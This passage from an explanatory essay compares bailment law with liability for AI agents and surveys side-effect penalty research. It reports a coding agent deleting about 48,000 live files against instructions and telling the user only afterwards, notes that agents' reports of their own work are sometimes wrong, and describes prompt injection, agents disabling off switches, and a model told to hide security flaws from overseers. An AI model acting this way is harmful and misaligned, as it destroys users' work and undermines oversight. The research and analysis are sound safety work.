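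Rubin gives a simpler reason from Louisiana, where handing goods to the wrong person does not end the deposit, so the holder still owes them to the owner.

Bailees and their customers can usually agree on a different standard of care for damage or theft. Lawyers often say the parties can't do the same for misdelivery. Newman thinks they could in principle but rarely do, and Smith suspects courts resist such agreements to protect customers who know little about the risks.

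An AI agent misdelivers when it emails a contract to the wrong person or pays the wrong account. Merrill and Smith's reasoning fits these cases quite well. Suppose a principal asks an agent to send a medical letter to Anna, and the address book contains two Annas. The provider knows much more than the principal about how the agent chooses between them, and strict liability would give the provider a reason to make the agent ask which one is meant. An agent has no friends to enrich by misdelivering on purpose, but an outsider can plant instructions in a web page or an email to make it send him something, and the principal may see only that the letter went to the wrong address.

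However, the chance of getting the item back in good condition, which makes misdelivery the milder loss for a suit, helps little with a letter. The principal usually still has the document but has lost its confidentiality, which can't be restored. The rule also assumes that the owner identified the right recipient. If the principal typed the wrong address, the agent delivered the letter as directed.

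### Who has to explain the loss

A musician leaves a violin at a repair shop, and it comes back cracked. She was not there and can't say what happened. American courts deal with this by moving the burden of proof between the two sides, in steps that Rubin sets out:

1. The musician proves that the shop took the violin and that it came back damaged, or did not come back at all. She does not have to show how the damage happened.
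2. The court then presumes that the shop was negligent, and the shop has to show that it wasn't. A paid repairer must disprove ordinary negligence. A borrower would have to disprove even slight negligence, and an unpaid keeper only gross negligence.
3. If the shop shows that a thief took the violin or that an overwhelming force, such as a flood, damaged it, the burden returns to the musician. She must prove that the shop carelessly exposed the violin to the danger, or failed to avoid the danger once it knew.

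The burden of proof shifts to the holder whoever benefits from the bailment, but the holder's tier of care determines how much they have to disprove. Roman law was more lenient towards volunteers, because it presumed fault against holders who owed reasonable care but not against those liable only for gross fault.

Some commentators dislike the phrase "shifting burden of proof" and say that the owner only gets a presumption, which the holder has to answer. The difference matters when the evidence is evenly balanced. The shop then loses if the burden of proof has moved to it, but the musician loses if the shop only had to produce some evidence of its care. Rubin found that courts in most cases speak of the burden of proof.

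It makes sense to require the holder to explain what happened because he was there. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be a log that the principal can inspect, which should record each command as it runs. A provider without such a log would have to bear the consequences of being unable to explain. Asking the agent afterwards is a poor substitute because agents' reports of their own work are sometimes wrong.

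The presumption of negligence makes most sense when the holder alone had control of the goods. A coding agent often works on its principal's own computer, alongside the principal and dozens of other programs. One developer accused Claude Code of repeatedly wiping his unsaved changes, then discovered that a tool he had built was resetting the folder. In that case, presuming that the agent was at fault would have been wrong.

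Louisiana courts have had to decide how much control an owner must give up for a deposit to exist. In one of Rubin's cases, a driver stayed in the front seat while a service station changed the fuses under the steering wheel, and the court held that he had not handed over the car. In another, a company left its plane at an airport overnight, and the court found a deposit although the company's president had kept the keys. A coding agent on a developer's laptop is like the mechanic in the first case. A Dot working on its own cloud computer is more like the airport, and it is fairer to expect an explanation from its provider.

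### Carriers and thieves

Under the traditional rule, a common carrier is liable for lost goods however careful he was, unless the cause was an act of God, such as lightning, or a public enemy, such as an invading army. In *Morse v Slue*, from the early 1670s, robbers took goods from a ship lying in the Thames with the usual guard on board. The merchant's side argued that merchants had to trust a ship's master and had no way to prove any particular fault on his part. The court held the master liable. He could have protected himself by stating his own terms when he accepted the goods, but he had not done so.

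The carriers' rule is a remnant of the strict rule in *Southcote's Case*, but Holt gave it a new justification in *Coggs v Bernard*. He said that without it, carriers could conspire with thieves so secretly that the owners would never find out.

Suppose a carrier is taking silk worth £1,000 to York, and a gang offers him £300 to leave the wagon unguarded. If he is liable only for carelessness that the owner can prove, he can take the money, report a robbery and pay nothing. If he is strictly liable for theft, he must pay the owner £1,000, so taking the bribe loses him £700. Strict liability also gives an honest carrier a reason to take precautions that nobody else can see. If hiring a guard for £5 reduces the chance of theft from 2% to 1%, it saves the carrier £10 in expected losses.

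The same reasoning would apply to an AI agent whose conduct nobody can observe. If a trainer knows only that a folder existed before the task and not after it, the trainer can't reward care and has to penalise the loss itself. But it is much easier to record an agent's commands than it was to watch a wagon on the road to York. With a complete record, a trainer can tell a careful agent from a careless one, which removes most of the reason for the carriers' rule.

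Strict liability also depends on the carrier being able to charge more for silk than for coal, or to refuse the silk, and a model in training can do neither. It also works only if the owner notices the loss. A merchant soon notices that his silk has not arrived, but a principal with 100,000 files may not notice a missing one for a year. If training penalises only the losses that somebody discovers, an agent may learn not to report losses.

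### The 48,000 files

The deletion of about 48,000 files in September 2026 is a hard case for these rules. The account comes from the user, who posted it on Reddit and later deleted the post, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* relies on TechRadar, and 24 Канал takes its details from there too, so their agreement adds little evidence.

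The user, whom the agent addressed as Craig, had a set of programs for analysing historical data on stock options. According to 24 Канал, he gave Claude Code 11 repair tasks and told it to make and test the repairs on copies. Ten went well. The other was to rebuild a test copy of the project, called the mirror.

Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, reports that Claude Code found that an existing script could not update the mirror in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, folder links that made the originals appear to be inside it. The script left the junctions in place but followed them and deleted the files they pointed to. Its log lists 55,550 deletions. Of these, 7,332 were in the old mirror, and Craig identified the remaining 48,218 as live project files. The local Git history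 did not help him recover them, and he had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. Claude Code did not tell him it had broken something until the script had finished.

One can call this carelessness within the terms, because Claude Code was trying to delete the mirror and had permission to do so. *Spooner v. Manchester* (1882), a decision of the highest court of Massachusetts, supports this view. A man driving a hired horse home took the wrong road by mistake. He noticed after five or six miles and returned by what he thought was the best route. The horse came to harm, but there was no evidence that he had been careless, so the owner needed to show conversion, which means treating someone else's property as one's own. Justice Field explained that a person who converts property bears all the risks of an owner, even accidents that nobody could have prevented. He distinguished this driver from hirers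 who had knowingly gone beyond their terms. The driver had used the horse as the contract contemplated, only for longer and on a different road, and had not meant to break the contract.

Field also described a stray cow that joined a passing drove in 1842 without the drove owner's knowledge. The cow went to New Hampshire, spent the season in the drove owner's pasture and came back in the autumn. The court found no conversion. Craig's case is somewhat similar, because his originals ended up among the copies without the agent noticing.

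But the cow came home, and Field treated destroying property differently from taking it down the wrong road. Destroying property, like selling it or hiring it out, is conversion even if the person has honestly mistaken his rights. If the owner of the drove had slaughtered all his cattle, including the stray, he would presumably have had to pay for the stray. Claude Code ran a deletion command on the wrong files, which is more like a clerk burning the wrong pile of papers than accidentally setting them alight by knocking over a candle.

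The deletion therefore seems better described as a departure from terms, especially as Craig had expressly told the agent to leave the originals alone. This reading is not certain, because Field was writing about people who misjudge their rights, and the agent was mistaken about where the files were. Its advantage for software is that a court would not have to decide what a language model intended, since Field considered intention only when the act itself was ambiguous, and deletion is not ambiguous.

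If the loss came from carelessness, liability depends on the tier. Checking a folder for links before emptying it takes very little effort compared with losing 48,000 files, so failing to check was probably ordinary negligence, and a paid holder would be liable. Gross negligence is more doubtful, because the agent had completed ten tasks properly, although it had also trusted a large deletion to a script it had just written. An unpaid holder might therefore not be liable. If the loss came from a departure from the terms, both holders would be liable.

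The difference is greatest for a holder who has been careful. Suppose the agent had checked for links with a standard tool, and a bug in the tool had hidden all 614. A careful programmer would probably have made the same mistake, so it would not be negligent. The holder would still be liable under the rule on departures, because the owner's terms excluded the originals. Most commenters on Craig's post blamed him for not keeping a remote copy. An owner's carelessness can reduce a negligence claim, but traditionally it is no defence to conversion.

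A trainer could imitate the rule on departures by comparing the original files before and after the task and penalising every change. That is easier than judging how well the agent checked, but it gives no credit to the careful agent with the faulty tool. The other option is to prevent the agent from accessing the originals. Antipov notes that Claude Code has a built-in sandbox, which limits the files its commands can access, but that it doesn't work on Windows without WSL2, an add-on for running Linux. As far as the reports show, Craig set his terms only in his instructions.

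## How do side-effect penalties work?

One of the simplest side-effect penalties compares a principal's files before and after a task and subtracts points for every change. But if the principal edits some of those files while the agent is working, the agent loses points for edits it didn't make. AI researchers have designed better penalties under the name impact regularization. Most of this work dates from 2017 to 2022, and the agents in its experiments were small programs moving around simulated grids, not language models with access to a person's files.

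### Reward minus λ times impact

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general form that covers most of the proposals:

total reward = task reward − λ × d(s, b)

Here s is the actual state of the agent's surroundings, such as which files exist and what they contain. The baseline, b, is the state to compare it with, such as the files as they would be if the agent had done nothing. The impact measure, d, turns the difference between s and b into a number. The penalty weight, λ, is the number of task-reward points deducted for each unit of impact.

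In the earlier example of the 40 page references, d was the number of unrelated files the agent deleted, and λ was first a tenth of a point and then one point. That example was easy because somebody had already decided which files were unrelated. Impact regularization is meant to work without such a list.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) explains why its method subtracts a penalty for side effects from the agent's reward instead of banning them. An agent crossing a room can smash a vase on the shortest path or lose a little time walking round it. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs. Both changes are permanent, so a ban on permanent changes would save the vase but rule out the omelette. A penalty of the right size outweighs the time saved by smashing the vase but not the value of the omelette, so the agent walks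 round the vase and still breaks the eggs.

The formula therefore penalises intended changes as well as side effects, and distinguishes between them only by whether the task reward outweighs the penalty.

### Three baselines

The most obvious baseline is the state of the surroundings when the agent began. With this baseline, the agent loses points for everything that has changed since then, whoever changed it. Krakovna and colleagues tested the consequences in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns its reward for walking to a certain square, and can get there equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. Eating the sushi can't be undone, so the agent avoids the penalty by removing the dish. An agent with this baseline and access to a shared folder would have a similar reason to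 stop its principal's colleagues from deleting their own drafts.

The inaction baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. The customer would still have eaten the sushi, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline causes a problem in a second simulation, where the agent earns 50 points for lifting a vase off the belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as impact, and the agent keeps losing points for as long as the vase survives.

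Suppose the agent loses one point for each step the vase is safe, and 18 steps remain. Leaving the vase safe earns 50 − 18 = 32 points, while putting it back on the belt after two steps and letting it break earns about 48. Researchers call this offsetting: the agent collects its reward for the rescue and then undoes it. An agent that rescues photographs from a failing disk would have the same reason to delete them afterwards.

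*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) avoids this with the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. The agent incurs a penalty once, when it lifts the vase. On the next step the vase is safe whether or not the agent acts, so leaving it alone adds no penalty.

However, looking only one step ahead misses delayed damage. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline also includes the broken vase. The penalty can catch such damage by comparing predictions of how events would unfold with and without the action, but this requires a good model of the surroundings. Turner and colleagues also assume in both predictions that the agent does nothing further. Lindner and colleagues criticise this assumption because, when an agent jumps, the prediction leaves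 out its plan to land.

The table shows how Krakovna and colleagues' agents behaved with each baseline. The agents used a version of relative reachability, an impact measure explained below, that also puts a small penalty on reversible changes.

| Baseline | Compares the present with | Sushi for the customer | Vase about to break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The moment the agent began | Agent takes it away | Agent rescues it |
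| Inaction | What would have happened without any action by the agent | Agent leaves it alone | Agent rescues it, then puts it back |
| Stepwise inaction | What would have happened without the agent's latest action | Agent leaves it alone | Agent rescues it |

An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi restaurant and 0.98 with the vase, on a scale from 0 (undesired behaviour) to 1 (desired behaviour). An agent whose penalty used the wrong baseline scored 0, so a badly designed penalty was worse than having no penalty.

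The stepwise baseline has its own drawback, because undoing things is sometimes sensible. In an example that Lindner and colleagues discuss, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless somebody shuts the door. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not reduce the penalty. Closing the door undoes a means to the task, whereas putting the rescued vase back on the belt undoes the task's result. Lindner and colleagues conclude that existing baselines either allow both kinds of undoing or discourage both. They suggest using a map of causes and effects to distinguish the two, but leave the problem open for tasks without a clear end point.

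Doing nothing can also be unsafe. An agent driving a car on a winding road will crash if it does nothing at any moment. Krakovna and colleagues note that the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats, since the crash would have spilt it anyway. An agent that pays its principal's bills is in a similar position, because if it does nothing, the rent goes unpaid.

### Relative reachability

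The other half of the design is the impact measure. A simple one is how hard it is to return to the baseline state. If the agent can't return, the measure takes its maximum value of 1. Breaking a hundred vases then carries the same penalty as breaking one, so after the first vase the agent has no reason to spare the rest.

Krakovna and colleagues instead consider every state that the agent could have reached. Relative reachability is the average loss of access to those states:

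d(s, b) = (1/N) × Σ max(reach(b, x) − reach(s, x), 0)

The sum runs over all N possible states x. In the simplest version, reach(s, x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it can't. Taking the maximum with zero means that only lost access affects the penalty.

Suppose an agent can delete files but not restore them, and it works in a folder with two files, a syllabus and a set of notes. The folder has four possible states: both files, only the syllabus, only the notes, and neither. With both files in place, the agent can reach all four. If it deletes the syllabus, it can reach only two (only the notes, and neither), so d = 2/4 = 0.5. If it deletes the notes too, it can reach only the empty folder, so d = 3/4 = 0.75. The simpler measure would give 1 in both cases.

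Now suppose the agent can restore deleted files from a recycle bin. It can still reach all four states, so d = 0. In another version of the measure, each step needed to reach a state reduces its value by 1%. Deleting the syllabus then has an impact of about 0.005, because restoring it takes a little time. So relative reachability is closely related to proposals that classify actions by whether they can be undone.

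The measure distinguishes losing one file from losing two, but it hardly distinguishes losing ten from losing everything on the disk. Each permanent deletion halves the number of states the agent can reach, so k deletions give d = 1 − 1/2ᵏ. Ten deletions score 0.999, and the 48,218 project files that Craig lost would score only about a thousandth more.

It is also slow to compute, because the exact version requires checking, for every pair of states, whether the agent can get from one to the other. If each of 30 files in a folder can be present or absent, the folder has more than a billion possible states. Krakovna and colleagues accept that the exact calculation is impractical outside small simulations, and suggest using a representative sample of states.

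### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues look at goals instead of states. Spilt paint gets in the way of every goal that involves a clean floor, and a broken machine gets in the way of everything the machine could have made. In attainable utility preservation, the trainer chooses some extra goals that the agent is not supposed to pursue. The penalty depends on how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve them:

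total reward = task reward − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(nothing)

Qᵢ(a) is the best total score the agent could still expect on extra goal i after taking action a. Qᵢ(nothing) is the best it could expect after doing nothing at that moment, so the formula uses the stepwise baseline. Dividing by the sum of the scores stops the penalty from depending on the units the trainer measures them in.

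Suppose the agent with the two-file folder has three extra goals. Printing the syllabus is worth 10 points, emailing the notes is worth 8, and freeing disk space is worth 2. Deleting the syllabus permanently takes the first goal from 10 to 0, leaves the second at 8, and raises the third from 2 to 4. The sizes of these changes add up to 10 + 0 + 2 = 12. Dividing by the original total of 10 + 8 + 2 = 20 gives an impact of 0.6. Turner and colleagues usually set λ to 0.67, which would make the penalty for the deletion 0.4 points.

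If the file only goes to a recycle bin, the agent can restore it and then print it. The researchers usually discount by 0.4% per step, so printing the syllabus is now worth 9.96. The values of the other two goals don't change, so the impact is 0.04/20 = 0.002.

The extra disk space adds to the penalty even though it is an improvement. Turner and colleagues count gains so that an agent is penalised for disabling its off switch. An agent that does this is better able to pursue almost any goal than one about to be shut down, so a measure that counted only losses would not penalise it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that counting gains can also discourage an agent from making useful changes.

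In the experiments, a program generated goals at random instead of using sensible ones such as printing a syllabus. The theory was that an action that ruins many arbitrary goals will probably also ruin the ones people care about. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) used a similar idea to reward agents for keeping possible future tasks achievable.

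### From small grids to SafeLife

Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in five gridworlds, which are board-like simulations where the agent moves one square at a time. Each tested for one side effect. In four of them, the agent could earn its reward without causing it. In the gridworld with the off switch, the agent could reach its goal only by disabling the switch, so the best outcome was to accept the shutdown and earn nothing. The five side effects were:

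- pushing a crate into a corner, where nobody can get it out
- bumping into a person who is pacing up and down
- disabling the off switch
- putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt
- stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

An ordinary agent avoided only the last two. An agent with relative reachability, using the inaction baseline, failed with the off switch and the vase. Attainable utility preservation succeeded in all five only when the agent had a perfect model of the gridworld and could plan nine steps ahead. An agent that learned without a model disabled the off switch. The standard set-up used 30 random goals, but five were enough to protect the crate. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to do equally well if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains, which suggests that these two changes mattered more than whether the penalty was based on states or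 goals.

Krakovna and colleagues then tested combinations of baselines and measures, running each combination 20 times. In their version of the crate test, relative reachability and attainable utility came close to the best possible score with every baseline. The simpler measure, which treats all permanent changes as equal, scored 0 with every baseline. An agent with no penalty also scored 0.

These scores probably overstate how well the penalties work. For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of λ from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best average performance, measured by a hidden score that included the side effects. A trainer who had such a score for real tasks could train the agent on it instead of using a penalty.

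SafeLife, which Wainwright and Eckersley describe in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), is a much larger test based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a grid live, die or appear according to how many living neighbours they have, so small disturbances can spread a long way. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli rewarded agents for building patterns of grey cells or removing red ones. The reward ignored green cells, and they measured side effects by how far the final arrangement of green cells differed from what would have developed without the agent.

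The penalty used a single extra goal, taken from a neural network trained to compress each view of the game into one number. The agents trained for five or six million steps on sets of eight randomly generated levels. The table compares their results with those of agents that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | Task reward |
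|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, simple levels | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

Surprisingly, agents with a penalty sometimes earned more reward. Turner and colleagues suspected that the penalty happened to guide the agent's learning, but they did not establish why. They were also puzzled that one extra goal worked well while four or eight did not, since more goals had helped in the gridworlds.

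The experiment also included a penalty for any difference from the starting state, like comparing a folder before and after a task. On the three tasks without random new cells, this penalty protected green cells about as well as attainable utility preservation, or better, but its agents earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, those agents wandered and usually earned no reward.

The benefits of attainable utility preservation varied a good deal. In a second experiment on the simple levels, agents using it caused just over half the usual side effects, compared with 28% in the first. The main results also come from levels the agents had trained on. When every episode used a new level, side effects tended to increase, although the agents still caused fewer than those without a penalty.

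### How large should λ be?

If λ is too small, the penalty doesn't deter the agent from causing damage, and if λ is too large, the agent does nothing. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, the upper limit is exactly 1. Reaching the goal earns one point and ends the episode, after which the agent can't achieve any of its extra goals. The penalty divided by the scale is then 1, so the total reward for finishing is 1 − λ. When λ is above 1, that reward is negative and the agent is better off never finishing.

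In the second SafeLife experiment, λ rose gradually during training because an agent that faces a high λ too early learns to do nothing before it has time to find a careful way of doing the task. The agent worked well when λ rose to 0.1, became more cautious at 0.5, and stopped moving altogether at higher values.

There may be no value of the penalty weight λ that lets the agent do its task and also stops it from doing needless damage. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for merging two photo albums, and the merge has an impact of 2. It can gain another point by wiping a third album to save time, which adds an impact of 0.5. The agent will do the merge only if 2λ is less than 10, so λ must be below 5. It will spare the third album only if 0.5λ is more than 1, so λ must be above 2. In this case, any value between 2 and 5 works.

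But suppose the merge earns only 3 points. The agent now does a clean merge only if λ is below 1.5, and still spares the third album only if λ is above 2, so no λ satisfies both. As λ rises past 1.6, the agent goes straight from wiping the album to doing nothing. In general, a suitable λ exists only if the task earns more per unit of impact than the damaging shortcut does.

A common way to find λ is to start with a high value and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range can be narrow, so lowering λ by a fixed step may turn an idle agent into a harmful one. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that the person lowering λ may not notice that the agent has become harmful, because some of the damage may appear only much later.

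λ also has to convert units. A trainer who measures the task in corrected page references and the impact in lost states has to decide how many references a lost state is worth, and nothing in either measure supplies the answer.

### Learning the penalty from people

Another approach learns from people which side effects they mind, instead of using a general impact measure. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) proposes a version that also avoids λ. The agent puts its task first and reduces side effects second, but the user allows it to do the task somewhat less well in order to cause less damage. This allowance is called slack.

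*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022) uses the example of a robot that pushes a box across a room and dirties a rug. Suppose the shortest route crosses the rug and takes 40 seconds, while the fastest route around it takes 44. If the robot is allowed at least four seconds of extra time, called slack, it goes around the rug. With less slack, it has to cross at least part of the rug.

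The researchers also give a method for finding the smallest slack that avoids all damage. A program finds the best plan, bans every action that causes a side effect, finds the best remaining plan and takes the difference in expected cost between the two. If the rug covers the whole floor, no second plan exists and the user has to choose a slack. In the tests where the agent could avoid damage, the necessary slack was typically within 15% of the expected cost of the task.

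Saisubramanian and colleagues compared several ways of teaching an agent what to avoid in simulated 15-by-15 grids. The agent needed the fewest examples when a supervisor stopped it and named a better action. Having the supervisor approve or reject randomly chosen actions also reduced the damage considerably after 500 answers, provided that the supervisor rejected mild as well as severe damage. Demonstrations were less reliable because the agent learned nothing about places the demonstrator never visited.

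The agent also has to perceive what matters. It learned less well when the researchers removed the floor type from its description of the room. Similarly, an agent that sees only file names and sizes can't learn to take special care of files that have no other copy.

Slack is easier for a principal to understand than λ, since it can be stated as "take up to 10% longer to avoid damage". However, Saisubramanian and colleagues designed the method for damage that is undesirable but not safety-critical, and the task still comes first. Baude would presumably have preferred to keep the old page numbers rather than lose his syllabus. Saisubramanian and colleagues also suggest that people rearrange the agent's surroundings, for example by removing the rug.

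### Adjusting λ during use

In May 2026, Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replaced the fixed λ with one that changes while the agent works. The main agent proposes several actions and scores how useful each would be. One of the options is a cautious default, such as doing nothing. Other programs, called overseers, score every option too, and the penalty for an action is the total difference between their scores for it and their scores for the default. The system picks the action with the highest usefulness minus λ times the penalty. It then observes whether the action did harm and updates λ:

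new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 0 for a harmless action and up to 1 for a harmful one. The operator chooses α, the acceptable average loss, and η, the size of the adjustments. With α at 0.10 and η at 0.1, a fully harmful action raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one action in ten is fully harmful and the other nine are harmless.

Overman and Bayati prove a limit on the average loss after T steps:

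average loss ≤ α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1)/T

Here λ₀ is the starting value and λ* is a value high enough that the system always chooses the default. If λ₀ is 0, λ* is 1 and η is 0.1, the average can exceed the target by up to 11 percentage points after 100 steps, but only 1.1 after 1,000. The proof holds whatever situations the agent meets, but it assumes that the default is harmless and that the overseers' scores distinguish every other action from it.

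One experiment used 300 programming tasks from the SWE-bench benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each task, with different amounts of effort. For about half the tasks, the researchers secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough solution. Ten overseers, all running the weaker model Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each solution. The default was the least thorough solution, which never contained a planted flaw.

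| Method | Flawed solutions chosen | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Adjusted λ, target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Adjusted λ, target 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system stayed close to its targets but lost much of its performance. With the 5% target, it gained only 2.3 of the 17 percentage points that separate the default from the most thorough solutions. It lost less in a text adventure game from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that labels unethical choices. There, a 10% target reduced violations from 21.5% to 10.9%, while the average reward fell from 54 to 49.

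With this method, the operator chooses an acceptable rate of harm, and the system adjusts λ to match. Choosing a rate makes more sense for small, frequent mistakes than for rare disasters, and Overman and Bayati say that their method is less suited to the latter. An agent could wipe one home directory in every thousand tasks and still meet a target of 1%. The method also relies on harm being detected. If nobody notices that a file is missing, the deletion counts as harmless and λ goes down.

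### What the measures leave out

In the folder example, permanently deleting the syllabus had a relative reachability score of 0.5. Deleting a worthless temporary file instead would also score 0.5, because the basic formula gives every state the same weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding weights that the agent could learn from people.

Increasing λ does not fix this. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It chooses the process that makes the least waste, even if that waste is toxic and another process would release more oxygen, which is harmless. A higher λ can make the agent shut the plant down, but it can't make the agent prefer the oxygen. Naiff and Goel make the same point with an extreme case. Over a billion years, an agent's small actions might shift the orbits of the planets, and a measure based on displaced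 mass would rate that as a far greater impact than killing everyone on Earth. They conclude that a useful measure must take some account of what people care about.

The measures are also defined from the agent's point of view instead of the owner's. Relative reachability concerns the states the agent can reach, and attainable utility preservation concerns the goals it could achieve. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues object in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others* that preserving an agent's own abilities is not enough, and that the agent's effects on others need explicit attention.

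Claude, for example, could not reach the earlier versions of Baude's syllabus in Dropbox, so relative reachability would treat the deletion as permanent, although Baude could reverse it. The opposite mistake is more worrying. If an agent moves the only copy of a file to a server that only the agent can open, the measured impact is small because the agent can easily put the file back, even though the owner has lost it.

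*Be Considerate* (2021) describes agents that consider other people's future welfare and ability to act, and can give more weight to particular individuals or groups. A trainer could use this to favour the principal over a stranger. But the weights apply to people rather than possessions, so somebody would still have to tell the agent who owns each file.

Side-effect penalties also don't account for permission. If a principal tells an agent to delete an old installer permanently, the deletion has the same impact as it would without permission, and the task reward has to outweigh the penalty. Conversely, an act without permission can leave almost no impact to measure, as when a borrower rides a horse north against the owner's terms but returns it unhurt, or an agent reads its principal's private letters but leaves them unchanged.

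## Can care be graded by whether an action can be undone?

A principal can recover an old photo album that an agent has moved to the recycle bin, but probably not one that the agent has erased from the disk. Several proposals from 2026 sort an agent's actions by whether they can be undone and adjust the precautions to match. Relative reachability rests on a similar idea, but these proposals don't require anyone to count the states an agent can reach. They also work through software around the model while it does a task, rather than through training.

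The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) cites as a precedent *Leave No Trace* (Eysenbach and colleagues, 2017), in which simulated robots learned both to do a task and to return to their starting point. A robot did not take a step if it expected to have trouble returning. In *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2021), a program learned to guess which of two situations came first. A whole vase always comes before a broken one, so the guess is easy and the change is probably permanent. The guess is no better than chance for an open door and a closed one, because people open and close doors all the time. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) credits this line of work with making reversibility a matter of degree.

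These agents learned from experience what they could undo. That is fine in a simulation, but an agent should not have to make real bank transfers to learn that they are final. The newer systems mostly rely on people to write down in advance how to undo each tool's effects.

### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi's November 2026 classification gives each action a class from R0 to R4 and suggests how freely an agent may take it. The table adds some everyday examples.

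| Class | What it covers | Examples | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Actions that change nothing outside the agent | Reading a file, searching an inbox, checking a balance | Act |
| R1, restorable | The principal can put everything back exactly as it was | Editing a private file after saving a copy, moving an email to another folder | Act, then tell the principal |
| R2, compensable | A known further step leads to an acceptable result at a limited cost | Paying for a hotel room that has a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or use a budget the principal has approved |
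| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who can open a folder, changing a mail password, making a payment that only the bank can reverse | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Erasing the only copy of a file, emailing a contract to an outsider, sending money that nobody can get back | Never act without explicit permission |

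An agent with an approved budget of $50, for instance, could book three rooms that each cost $15 to cancel, but would have to ask before booking a fourth. Unlike the tiers of care, the classes don't depend on who benefits from the task.

R1 is harder to satisfy than it looks, because someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the principal must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. A log of old sharing settings meets the first condition but is of little use to a principal who lacks the authority to restore them.

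An operator can move some actions into R1 by saving a copy first. The software must confirm that the copy exists before the agent acts; otherwise, the action keeps its original class. A saved copy can't lower the class of a payment or a disclosure. An unclassified tool counts as R4 unless a trusted description of it supports a lower class.

The software that Waghmare and Sufi tested responded to the five classes in only two ways. It requested approval for R2, R3 and R4, and applied the user's existing permissions to R0 and R1. Operators can also configure it to refuse the higher classes.

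Waghmare and Sufi also drafted labels for 536 tools that AI agents can connect to. They put 333 in R0, mostly because many tools only look things up. Of the 203 that change something, they labelled 115 irreversible and only 31 restorable.

### Undoing a step after the request changes

Sometimes an agent has to undo a step that was correct when it took it, because the principal has since changed the request. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, divide actions into four classes for this purpose:

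- **Idempotent** actions, such as reading a file or looking up a flight, leave the world as it was, so the agent has nothing to undo.
- **Reversible** actions have an exact inverse. If the agent created a file, it deletes it.
- **Compensable** actions have no exact inverse, but a further step can make the result acceptable. The agent sends a correction to an email, or cancels a ticket and pays the fee.
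- **Irreversible** actions have no workable remedy. After a settled payment, or the deletion of unique data without a backup, the agent can't fully meet a new request that conflicts with what it did.

The first name is a little misleading. Programmers normally call an action idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, and deleting a file fits that definition even when the deletion can't be undone.

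Compensating actions come from database design. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting a long job into steps and pairing each step with another that makes up for it. If an agent books a flight and a hotel and then finds that the conference is full, it cancels the hotel and then the flight.

Zhai and colleagues' method is designed to avoid undoing more than necessary. In one test, an agent had researched venues, drafted a budget and sent out a proposal for an indoor dinner when the user asked for an outdoor barbecue instead. The method finds the first compensable or irreversible step that conflicts with the new request, which here was sending the proposal. It keeps the eight steps before that, compensates for the proposal, and replans the rest.

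Over 1,008 runs with simulated tools, they compared this selective method with starting from scratch. A language model graded the results from 1 to 5. The selective method scored 3.07 and threw away 0.78 completed steps per run, while starting from scratch scored 3.17 and threw away 11.41. Agents that knew the final request from the beginning scored 3.79, so neither kind of undoing fully made up for the late change.

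### Blocking what the agent can't undo

To use POLAR, a system by Kang and colleagues, someone who knows the agent's tools first writes down how to reverse each tool's effects. Before the agent makes a proposed change, POLAR searches these notes for a sequence of steps that would undo it and scores each step from 0 to 1.

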